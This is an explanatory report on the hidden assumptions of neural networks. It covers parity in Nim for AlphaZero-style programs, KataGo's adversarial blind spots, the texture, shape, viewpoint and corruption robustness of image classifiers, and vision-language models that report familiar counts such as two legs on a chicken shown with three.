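The weakness in Go concerns unusual positions, but Nim may be difficult for neural networks even in ordinary positions. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A simple calculation gives perfect play. Write each heap's size in binary and count the ones in each column. An odd count gives 1 and an even count gives 0, and the resulting binary number is the nim-sum. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

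| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum is 010 in binary, or 2. The only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1, which makes every column even and the nim-sum 0. The opponent must change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd again. The first player can always restore the nim-sum to 0, and will eventually do so by taking the last counter.

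Now suppose the player cannot see the heap of 3. The visible heaps, 4 and 5, have a nim-sum of 1, so the player to move loses if the hidden heap contains one counter and wins otherwise. If the hidden heap is equally likely to have any size from 0 to 7, the chance that the position is lost is one in eight. The chance is the same for any two visible heaps in that range, so the player learns nothing about who is winning by looking at them. In chess, a player who could see most of the board would usually have a good idea of who was ahead.

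Computing each column of the nim-sum is a parity problem, which means determining whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. With ten digits, there are 512 odd strings and 512 even ones. Knowing nine of the digits doesn't improve on a guess, because the tenth can always reverse the answer. Neural networks usually learn by strengthening cues that improve their predictions a little. The networks that learned shortcuts in earlier experiments had an easy cue that was wrong for the task, but parity offers no partial cue at all.

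Self-play makes the problem harder because early games are full of mistakes. When a player loses from a winning position, training labels that position as lost. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, cite their earlier finding that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing the parity of moderately long strings.

### AlphaZero-style training on larger Nim boards

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13. The program used an LSTM, a network that reads its input as a sequence. The last column gives the score of a network that calls every position a win for the player to move. This score follows from the nim-sum and is not from their paper.

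| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy in predicting the winner | Score for always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | above 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis treat 50 per cent accuracy as guessing, which is right only if their test contained equal numbers of won and lost positions. They do not report whether it did. For five heaps they tested every position, and a network that had learned nothing about the nim-sum could have matched their network's 90 per cent. The program's choice of moves is better evidence. It found the best move far more often than a random player with five heaps, but hardly more often with seven.

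Even with five heaps, its skill was uneven. In the starting position, it gave the winning move, removing the heap of 9, a probability of 97.9 per cent. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, the network gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight. After more than four million simulations, the search had still barely explored the winning move.

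The seven-heap network spread its probabilities almost evenly over all the moves in the starting position, so they gave the search little guidance. Taking 7 counters from the heap of 11 wins, and so does taking 11 from the heap of 13. Even after four million simulations, each of these moves had received only about 1 per cent of the search.

To find the cause, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table that had a separate entry for each position. With five heaps, the table reached about 80 per cent accuracy in choosing moves, roughly twice the network's score. The training procedure can therefore produce good play when the program can memorise each position. A table would be impractical on a much larger board, though.

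Zhou and Riis also trained the original network on a version of Nim in which each player owns certain heaps, and it learned to play well within ten rounds of training. They see this as evidence that parity was the obstacle. But the best strategy in that version is always to take one counter from any heap you own, which would be easy to learn whatever made ordinary Nim difficult. The experiments also used only one type of network and at most 100 simulations per move in training, and they acknowledge that other designs might do better.

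Similar blind spots occur in chess. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million positions. According to Zhou and Riis, a conventional chess program would typically find the mate almost instantly.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, often by steering the game into familiar positions. An expert finds the best move in every legal position.

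They illustrate the difference with a Nim board that has one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. The first player wins by removing the heap of 2. After that, each turn can only remove a single counter, so the first player is certain to take the last one. A program that had memorised this opening would be a champion without any grasp of parity. If it had to take over a game with the heap of 2 and an unknown number of single counters, it would need parity to decide whether to take one or both counters from the heap of 2.

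Ordinary matches cannot show that a program is a champion in this sense, because the definition covers every possible opponent. Zhou and Riis measured champion-level play by rating each version of their program against its predecessors. Those ratings rose while the program still chose moves almost at random on seven heaps, so they mainly show that it had become better at beating its earlier versions.

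KataGo isn't a champion by the strict definition either, because the ring attacker beats it from the normal starting position. KataGo's dominance depends on the hidden assumption that its opponents will try to play well in the usual way.

### Is a deliberate search for weak positions a fair test?

The attacker's 97 per cent win rate is not a fair estimate of how often KataGo fails in ordinary use. Suppose, for illustration, one normal game in 100,000 contains a ring that KataGo misjudges. KataGo would then lose at most 0.001 per cent of normal games for this reason. A person who uses KataGo to review their own games can reasonably care more about this second figure.

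Perfect play is also out of reach in a game as complex as Go, so every program must have some weakness, and an attacker that can practise against a frozen copy has a great advantage. The ring attacker beats KataGo by exploiting a specific mistake. It used about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo and still loses to amateurs. If it had simply trained for longer and become the stronger player, its wins would be little evidence about KataGo's reliability.

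Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for a more reasonable test. A program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and an attacker should need a lot of computing power to learn to beat it. More speculatively, the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more. KataGo did poorly on the first standard, and its blunders are harder to excuse as an unavoidable limit of the game because amateurs can avoid them. However, its defences made attacks require more computing power and often made them less effective against deep search.

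Such a test is most useful where someone has a reason to look for weaknesses, as an opponent in Go does. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their attackers did. Adversarial search can therefore also reveal failures that years of normal use have missed.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, three of the attackers did relatively poorly against the victims they had trained to beat, which made those victims look more robust. The ninth attacker then beat all three victims, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those three attackers had probably got stuck during training.

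## What do image recognition systems assume about how objects look?

An image classifier learns what a cat looks like from the pictures people happened to take and label. ImageNet, the standard training set of the 2010s, has about 1.28 million pictures, mostly ordinary photographs. In these photographs, a cat is furry, the camera angle is familiar, the background is a likely place for a cat, and the image is reasonably sharp. A network can come to depend on any of these regularities. Researchers test which ones it depends on by changing one regularity while keeping the others the same, as far as they can.

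Many newer networks learn from hundreds of millions of images collected from the web, including drawings, blurry snapshots and photos taken from odd angles. This variety could remove their assumptions about how objects look, or leave similar ones about whatever is rare on the web.

### A cat with elephant skin

An elephant's skin and its outline both identify it in a photograph. Any small patch of the animal shows the skin, but recognising the outline requires combining information from across the picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested how well a network can classify images from small patches alone. The network, BagNet, processes only squares of 9 × 9 pixels and cannot use the long-range relations between them. Its five top-ranked classes included the right one for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet's test images, compared with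 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to test whether networks rely on shape or texture when the two conflict. One of the resulting images had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave it a 63.9 per cent probability of being an Indian elephant, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

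The full test had 1,280 such pictures, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. All four networks in the study had classified the original photographs correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then picked one of 16 categories. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two sources:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape share of 95.9 per cent. Among the convolutional networks, AlexNet had 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2.

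Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81 per cent, so convolution doesn't stop a network from using shape. A network trained on ordinary photographs can classify them well by texture, so training does little to make it learn other cues.

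### Taking away one cue at a time

Several details of this experiment may have exaggerated the contrast between networks and people. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills more of the picture than the shape does. Style transfer can also carry over colours and fragments of shape along with the texture. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape.

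Burgert and colleagues also object to forcing a choice between shape and texture. They took 800 photographs, weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shape, meaning the outlines of parts such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey.

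Twenty people and 12 networks classified the results. One of the networks was CLIP, which learned by matching web images with their captions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the score on unaltered photographs:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
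| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about four-fifths of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, but little more than a quarter when shuffling disrupted the local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The same architecture did much better on shuffled pictures after longer training on more heavily altered pictures. Part of that gain may come from training on similar damage, since some modern training methods blank out pieces of the picture.

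However, the alterations were not equally strong. The researchers found that the smoothing filter left about half of the fine surface variation, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18 per cent of the edge structure. A network that used both cues equally could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Shuffling also adds artificial seams between the pieces, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the results.

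People saw the same altered pictures, which partly answers this objection. The basic ResNet-50 scored 49 points below them when local shape was disrupted and 18 points below them when texture was smoothed. Whatever the exact strength of the alterations, it was evidently much worse than people at recognising an object from rearranged pieces.

### Why both results can be true

The two-cue example from earlier in the report shows how a network can give texture more weight than shape and still classify correctly without texture. Let s be the texture and c the shape, and suppose the network's output is 0.8s + 0.2c. As before, flipping s makes the answer wrong. But removing the texture (s = 0) only reduces an output of +1 to +0.2, which still has the right sign. A test that suppresses texture would therefore show that the network can classify correctly without it, while a test that puts the two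 cues in conflict would show that the network follows texture over shape.

The conflict test is more relevant to an object with a misleading surface, such as a car painted to look like brick. The suppression test is more relevant when a cue fades, as when a poor lens blurs the surface. Neither test measures how well a network can use one cue alone.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tried to measure how much networks rely on shape and texture. They note that a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape share, 80 per cent, as one that recognises 80 per cent of shapes and 20 per cent of textures. Their own collection has 6,000 images in 20 categories, half of them easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and half by texture, such as brain coral. Each network ranks all its possible classes,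 and the score for an image is 1 divided by the rank of the right class, so second place earns 0.5.

On this test, a ResNet-50 with basic training had a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older style-transfer pictures. Those older pictures were often hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose among all the ImageNet classes, their first guess matched the shape in 4 per cent of the older pictures and the texture in 21 per cent. On the new images, the figures were 46 and 63 per cent.

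Kim and colleagues also found that training networks to resist tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes raised their shape share on the older pictures but did not make them better at using shape on the new ones. The share can rise just because texture recognition got worse.

ResNet-50's even score depends partly on which categories the researchers picked, because the shape images and texture images belong to different categories. The test also can't refute the finding that networks often favor texture when it conflicts with shape, since the two cues never compete in the same image. The evidence has weakened the older claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased toward texture, but the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested still failed on the elephant-skinned cat.

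### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained the same ResNet-50 architecture from scratch on other kinds of image. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, except for chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing the texture most harmed networks trained on satellite images, where a class such as farmland or housing is largely a repeating pattern.

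Results also varied within ImageNet. Disrupting local shape hurt performance more than smoothing texture did for 88 per cent of its classes, but zebras, corn and stone walls depended unusually little on local shape. Since the architecture was the same throughout, these differences must come from the images and the task.

A test designed for everyday photographs therefore may not cover the assumption that matters for other kinds of images. A network that relies on colour may do worse when another hospital stains its tissue slides differently, as happened in the tumour-detection tests described earlier, although nobody in those tests isolated colour as the cause.

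### Recognising the whole arrangement

Even a network that uses the outline of an ear may not use the ear's position. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures, so random guessing among the nine categories would succeed on 1 in 81 pairs.

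Scores for the 86 networks ranged from almost nothing to nearly human level. A vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures recognised both members of 23.6 per cent of the pairs. SigLIP, a similar transformer trained on images and text from the web, scored 77.8 per cent, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower (75.0 against 76.4 per cent). One version of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without labels, scored 61.1 per cent. Training on repainted pictures greatly raised the shape share on the older test but hardly changed the anagram score.

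Doshi and colleagues studied how DINOv2, also a vision transformer, did this. When they restricted its attention layers so that each patch of the picture could draw only on patches one or two steps away, the anagram score dropped sharply, especially when they restricted the middle layers. When they allowed only distant patches instead, the score barely changed. The network was evidently combining information from widely separated parts of the picture.

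It is harder to tell which part of the training produced this ability, because the best networks differed from the ImageNet-trained transformer in both training data and learning objective. The anagrams are also computer-generated paintings, which may give an advantage to networks trained on many paintings.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It estimates that drawings, paintings and similar renditions make up at least 7.9 per cent (about 16 million) of a set of 200 million web images often used to train CLIP-style networks, and at least 0.4 per cent (roughly 5,000) of the images in ImageNet.

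Most of CLIP's apparent skill with unfamiliar styles, such as drawings, may come from having been trained on those styles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP networks on 57 million images that their filter had classified as natural photographs, and these networks did noticeably worse on drawings and paintings. CLIP could therefore still do badly on a style that is rare on the web.

### Seeing an object from another side

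People usually photograph a chair from the front or slightly to one side, and rarely from underneath. Networks trained on such photographs can come to depend on a familiar viewpoint. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues reported that the neural networks of the time often misclassified familiar objects in strange poses.

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, studied nine newer encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called features for other programs to use. A small movement of the camera should change the features only a little. The researchers therefore measured

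instability of view v = average distance between the features of v and those of neighbouring views

and labelled roughly the most unstable 3 per cent of views for each encoder. A clustering method split these views into two groups. Accidental views hide an object's depth, as when a painting is edge-on to the camera. The others show an object from an uncommon side.

To test recognition, they trained one extra layer on each encoder's features and tried it on new objects. ABO consists of computer-generated views of household products, and CO3D consists of frames from real videos. These are the percentages classified correctly:

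| Encoder | ABO: stable | ABO: uncommon | ABO: accidental | CO3D: stable | CO3D: uncommon | CO3D: accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.6 | 74.0 | 63.2 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 77.5 |
| DINOv2 | 95.3 | 76.4 | 72.2 | 98.9 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| SigLIP | 96.0 | 81.8 | 73.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 81.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 99.1 | 88.4 | 79.3 | 99.7 | 96.5 | 87.3 |

Accidental views caused the largest losses, but some of that loss is unavoidable because, for example, a painting seen edge-on is just a thin line. The study also has no human recognition scores for comparison. The uncommon views are better evidence of an assumption about viewpoint. In the real videos, SigLIP lost less than one percentage point on them, while DINOv2 lost 15.

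These figures don't give a strict ranking of the encoders, because each encoder was tested on the views that its own features marked as unstable. On a scale from 0 (no views in common) to 1 (identical views), the overlap between pairs of encoders averaged 0.12 for uncommon views and 0.52 for accidental ones. Differences in training data and methods seem to have given each encoder its own difficult angles. Replacing one encoder with another may therefore fix some failures and introduce others.

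A captioning program built on CLIP described a mattress seen from an unusual angle as a computer. Michalkiewicz and colleagues suggest that closed laptops are much more common than mattresses in training pictures taken from that angle. The caption was still fluent, so nothing in it indicated the mistake.

Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) later tested larger changes of viewpoint in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*. They used seven encoders, with no further training, to mark out an object in pictures from new angles, given labelled pictures from other angles. They compared each patch of a new picture with patches from the labelled pictures and combined the labels of the 30 most similar ones. The score measures how well the predicted area overlaps the true one, with 1 for a perfect match.

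| Encoder | Stored views at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° | Stored view at 0° only |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 |

With only one stored angle, DINOv3 lost about 4 per cent of its score and TIPS lost 31 per cent. Performance fell fastest over the first small rotations. The study defines zero degrees as the first frame of a video, which may not show the front of the object. It therefore measures how well features carry over from one view to another, and does not test whether a network recognises an object in an unusual pose.

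A network's performance also depends heavily on the task. SigLIP2 was among the best networks on the visual anagrams but had one of the lowest scores here. A network that can recognize an object from its overall arrangement evidently can't always match the object's parts from one side to another.

Even shifting a picture by a single pixel changed the predictions of encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 in up to 40 per cent of cases, according to work by Shifman and Weiss that Lilova and colleagues cite.

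### What stands behind the object

Most photographs of boats include water, so a network can learn to recognise a boat partly from the water, much as networks trained on the Waterbirds photographs came to depend on the background.

Wildlife cameras create a similar problem unintentionally. A fixed camera photographs every animal against the same scenery, so a network can learn to associate certain rocks or trees with certain species. Those associations no longer hold at a new location, but the lighting and mix of animals can also differ there, so a drop in accuracy doesn't measure reliance on the background alone.

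The overall score on ObjectNet, the 2019 collection on which retrained copies of ResNet-50 often disagreed, also does not show what caused a mistake. The images are natural photographs, so artistic style can't be the cause, but background and viewpoint both vary, and either could be.

Results from newer networks are mixed and less direct. Doshi and colleagues found that networks with high anagram scores also tended to do well on a test of whether they rely on the object or its background. Better recognition of whole shapes may reduce reliance on the background, but a correlation across networks doesn't establish this.

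The viewpoint study suggests that backgrounds may still help. Michalkiewicz and colleagues also tested CLIP without the extra layer, matching each picture directly to category names. Its accuracy fell from 78.6 per cent on stable views to 48.4 per cent on accidental ones in the real videos, and from 40.2 per cent to 0.8 per cent on the computer-generated products. Real surroundings may have given CLIP clues when the object itself was hard to recognise, but the two collections also differ in their categories and kinds of unstable view.

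The background often helps identify an object, as when a branch hides most of a bird but the sky and leaves around it are visible. To test whether a network depends too much on the background, a researcher would have to replace only the background and keep the object, its pose and the image quality fixed.

### How clean the picture is

ImageNet-C tests the assumption that pictures are clean. Released in 2019, it adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet's test images at five strengths. The altered images are a distribution shift for networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. The earlier experiment with pixelated pictures showed that such damage could make ResNet-50 lose most of its accuracy.

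A high score on ImageNet-C means less for a network trained on web images, because the network may have already trained on the same kinds of damage. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found noisy, blurred and badly compressed pictures in LAION, a large collection of web images.

To replace it, they invented six distortions that they thought would be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The other four cover it with stickers, cover it with geometric shapes, add digital glitches, or turn it into a checkerboard of light and dark squares. They applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs in 16 categories. They then tested 58 vision networks on these images, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample.

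Most of the networks did much worse on these images than on ImageNet-C, including many that had done well there. One large transformer trained on web images classified 99.8 per cent of the clean photographs correctly, but only 45.2 per cent of the mosaics and 24.6 per cent of the pictures with stickers. After further training on the distortions, it classified 80.6 per cent of the mosaics and 67.4 per cent of the pictures with stickers correctly, so many of the pictures it had missed still contained enough information to classify them.

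This looks like the same weakness on new distortions, but the comparison with people suggests that networks have also improved. Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best network did much better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard, and the two were roughly level on the other three distortions. People still did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The networks had probably never been trained on these distortions, so familiarity is a much weaker explanation for their performance here than on ImageNet-C.

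The result depends on which distortions the researchers chose and how strong they made them. They set the maximum strength so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. The comparison also uses the best of 58 networks, and the average network did far worse.

Li and colleagues suspect that the best networks combine many cues, probably including the background, so that they can still answer correctly when one is missing. Scores for how closely a network's mistakes matched a person's ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same pictures. A person checking a network's answers therefore can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to predict where it will fail.

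## Do large language and vision-language models carry assumptions of the same kind?

An image classifier learns its assumptions from pictures, but a vision-language model can also learn them from text. Most of these models join a vision encoder to a language model trained on enormous amounts of text, in which chickens have two legs and the Adidas logo has three stripes. The model can therefore give the right number of legs for an ordinary chicken without counting them.

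Researchers test vision-language models for such assumptions with counterfactual images, which show a familiar thing with one feature altered, such as a chicken with three legs. Most of the models tested often still give the usual number, such as two legs for the chicken. The evidence is more mixed for language models that have to work out rules through text.

### A familiar thing with one change

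*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called VLMBias, which mostly asks neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier tests had often asked leading yes-or-no questions, such as whether a car has square wheels, so a wrong answer could come from the wording.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered pictures, all five models identified every subject and answered every counting question correctly. The main test had 1,392 images, including three sizes of each picture. The table gives the five models' average results:

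| Subject | What changed | Correct | Familiar but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | A stripe, circle or other element | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
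| Optical illusions | The sizes, angles or positions compared | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | The contents of one cell | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Average | | 17.05% | 75.7% |

The illusions make the overall average harder to interpret. They require a yes or no, and half of the pictures are unaltered, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would score 50 per cent. For illusions, accuracy and the share of familiar wrong answers add up to almost 100 per cent, apparently because Vo and colleagues counted every wrong answer there as biased. Without the illusions, average accuracy falls to 11.4 per cent and the share of familiar wrong answers rises to 80.1 per cent.

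The models also usually failed when asked directly about the altered feature, such as whether a puma pictured with five legs was an animal with four legs. Across all subjects, they answered such questions correctly for only 25.1 per cent of the altered images.

### One row too many on a game board

The game-board task resembles the changes of board size described earlier, except that the model only has to count. Vo and colleagues used computer code to draw boards for chess (8 × 8 squares), Sudoku (9 × 9 squares), Go (19 × 19 lines) and xiangqi, or Chinese chess (10 × 9 lines). They added or removed exactly one row or column and asked how many there were. These are the percentages of correct answers:

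| Model | Chess | Go | Sudoku | Xiangqi | All boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.3 | 2.4 |
| o4-mini | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |

Each model answered two wordings of the question for each of 84 images, or 168 answers in all. The percentages imply that 19 of the five models' 840 answers were correct.

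AlphaGo Zero stops with an error when the board is the wrong size. A vision-language model instead outputs the standard size in an ordinary sentence, with no sign of an error. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much. Over five runs on the full set of tasks, o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 17.9 per cent accuracy and 91.3 per cent stated confidence. Their answers were also so consistent across runs that comparing them would rarely have revealed a mistake.

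### Prior knowledge or poor counting?

The perfect scores on unaltered pictures do not prove that the models can count, because recalling the usual number would produce the same scores. To separate the two explanations, Vo and colleagues calculated a bias rate:

bias rate = answers that match the familiar number / all answers

A model that counts badly should give a range of wrong numbers, while one that recalls the usual number should keep giving it. On the game boards, 93.5 per cent of answers were the usual number and only about 4 per cent were some other wrong number.

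Most of the alterations change the count by only one, which weakens this measure. A model that missed one line while counting a 20-line Go board would answer 19, the familiar number. But if miscounts were equally likely in either direction, it would answer 21 just as often. Miscounting can therefore explain some of the familiar answers, but not such a large majority.

People and specialised models could do much better on the same pictures. Vo and colleagues showed pictures of animals to 78 people. On the altered animals, those who saw each picture for two seconds were right 93.8 per cent of the time, and those who saw it for a fifth of a second were right half the time. The researchers made Moondream-2B, a small model, list the coordinates of each item it counted, and it scored 74.4 per cent on the animals. Molmo-7B-D, which can also point to items, scored 60.7 per cent on the game boards.

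Removing the background raised the five models' average accuracy from 17.05 to 38.14 per cent and lowered the bias rate from 75.70 to 35.12 per cent. The edited images showed little more than the legs of animals, and removed or greatly changed what surrounded the items in computer-drawn subjects. The models evidently relied on recognising the subject. However, answers that were wrong in some other way rose from about 7 to 27 per cent, so the models often still couldn't count correctly when the familiar subject was hidden.

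The expectation does not have to come from memory. Vo and colleagues drew new grids in which the number of circles or tally marks rose regularly towards the centre, then changed one cell. Of the models' wrong answers, 56 per cent were the number that would have fitted the surrounding pattern.

### Does the vision encoder notice the extra leg?

A model could miss the fifth leg because its encoder never registered it, or because the rest of the model did not use that information. Vo and colleagues investigated this with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal numbers, h, and computes

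p(five legs) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and constant b, not the network. If the probe does well on new pictures, h contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

The researchers needed access to a model's internals, so they used LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, instead of one of the original five. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs. These are the accuracies, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

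| Where the answer came from | Animals: four or five legs | Plain rectangles: four or five |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after conversion for the language model | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The complete model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The complete model answered "four" for 99.4 per cent of the five-legged animals. Its last layer still contained most of the information about the extra leg, so the failure seems to come mainly from how the model turned that information into an answer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge.

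That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment's evidence. The complete model also did poorly on plain rectangles, where it had no familiar number to recall, so part of the problem is weak counting. The probe was also trained on thousands of examples of this one distinction, and it might have detected traces of the image editing as well as the leg. The result shows that the small model's encoder distinguished the two sets of pictures, but not that GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro fail for the same reason.

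### Have newer models got better?

GPT-5 scored 30.7 per cent on VLMBias, compared with 20.3 per cent for o4-mini, the best of the original five models. Its largest gain over o4-mini was in counting chess pieces, where it scored 84.7 per cent against 44.1 per cent. It also did better on flags (25.8 against 14.6 per cent) and logos (about 15 against 9 per cent), but it still got only 4.8 per cent of the animals right. Its reported score on the game boards, 18.15 per cent, may be a mistake, because the same figure is reported for the patterned grids and no whole number of correct answers out of 168 gives that percentage.

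*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. Most involve small counts, such as a rabbit with four ears, so difficult counting is less of a problem. People saw each picture for a few seconds, then chose from four answers. The majority answer among 25 people was right for 98.9 per cent of the ordinary pictures and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones.

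The 16 models in the study averaged 91.6 per cent on ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on altered ones. On the altered pictures, they gave the familiar number in 39.1 per cent of cases and another wrong number in 11.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score on ordinary pictures (96.9 per cent) but scored 47.5 per cent on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, did best on altered pictures, at 64.6 per cent.

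The average of 49.5 per cent on CounterCount is much higher than the 17 per cent on VLMBias, but this doesn't show that models have improved, because CounterCount uses different pictures and many of its alterations are larger. The multiple-choice format explains little of the difference, since the models averaged 46.8 per cent when they had to supply the number themselves. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning in the main test, so their figures may understate what some models can do.

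The models missed removed parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual number 64 to 67 per cent of the time when a part was missing, as with a three-legged dog, but only 22 to 36 per cent of the time when there were extra parts.

The two studies had different results on whether larger models are more biased. Vo and colleagues compared a small and a large model from each of two open families, and in both families the larger model gave the familiar wrong answer more often. In CounterCount, larger models generally did better on altered pictures, except in the Gemma-3 family. So Vo and colleagues' result doesn't support a general rule that more knowledge brings more bias.

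*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which extends the question beyond counting. Its altered pictures include objects with missing parts, rearranged fashion logos and everyday things in the wrong colour. It also has brain scans in which the researchers replaced the tumour region with the same region from another type of MRI scan, so the tumour no longer matches the surrounding tissue.

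GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3 per cent on the original pictures to 46.7 per cent on the altered ones, and 51.3 per cent of its answers to the altered pictures followed the familiar expectation. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 70.7 to 46.6 per cent. The open models scored between 27.5 and 40.3 per cent on the altered pictures.

These figures come from a deliberately difficult test, in which the prompt states what is normally true before asking the question. This encourages the error that the study measures. GPT-5 also got more than a fifth of the original questions wrong, so prior knowledge is not its only difficulty. None of the three studies tested GPT-6 Astra, and the newest models may do better.

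### Telling the model to look again

Telling models to be careful raised accuracy by only a few points, which suggests that the problem is not just a careless first answer. When Vo and colleagues told the five models not to rely on prior knowledge, accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points. Asking the models to double-check raised it by 2.7 points. In CounterCount, a warning that some pictures had been altered and might contain unrealistic counts added 4.3 points.

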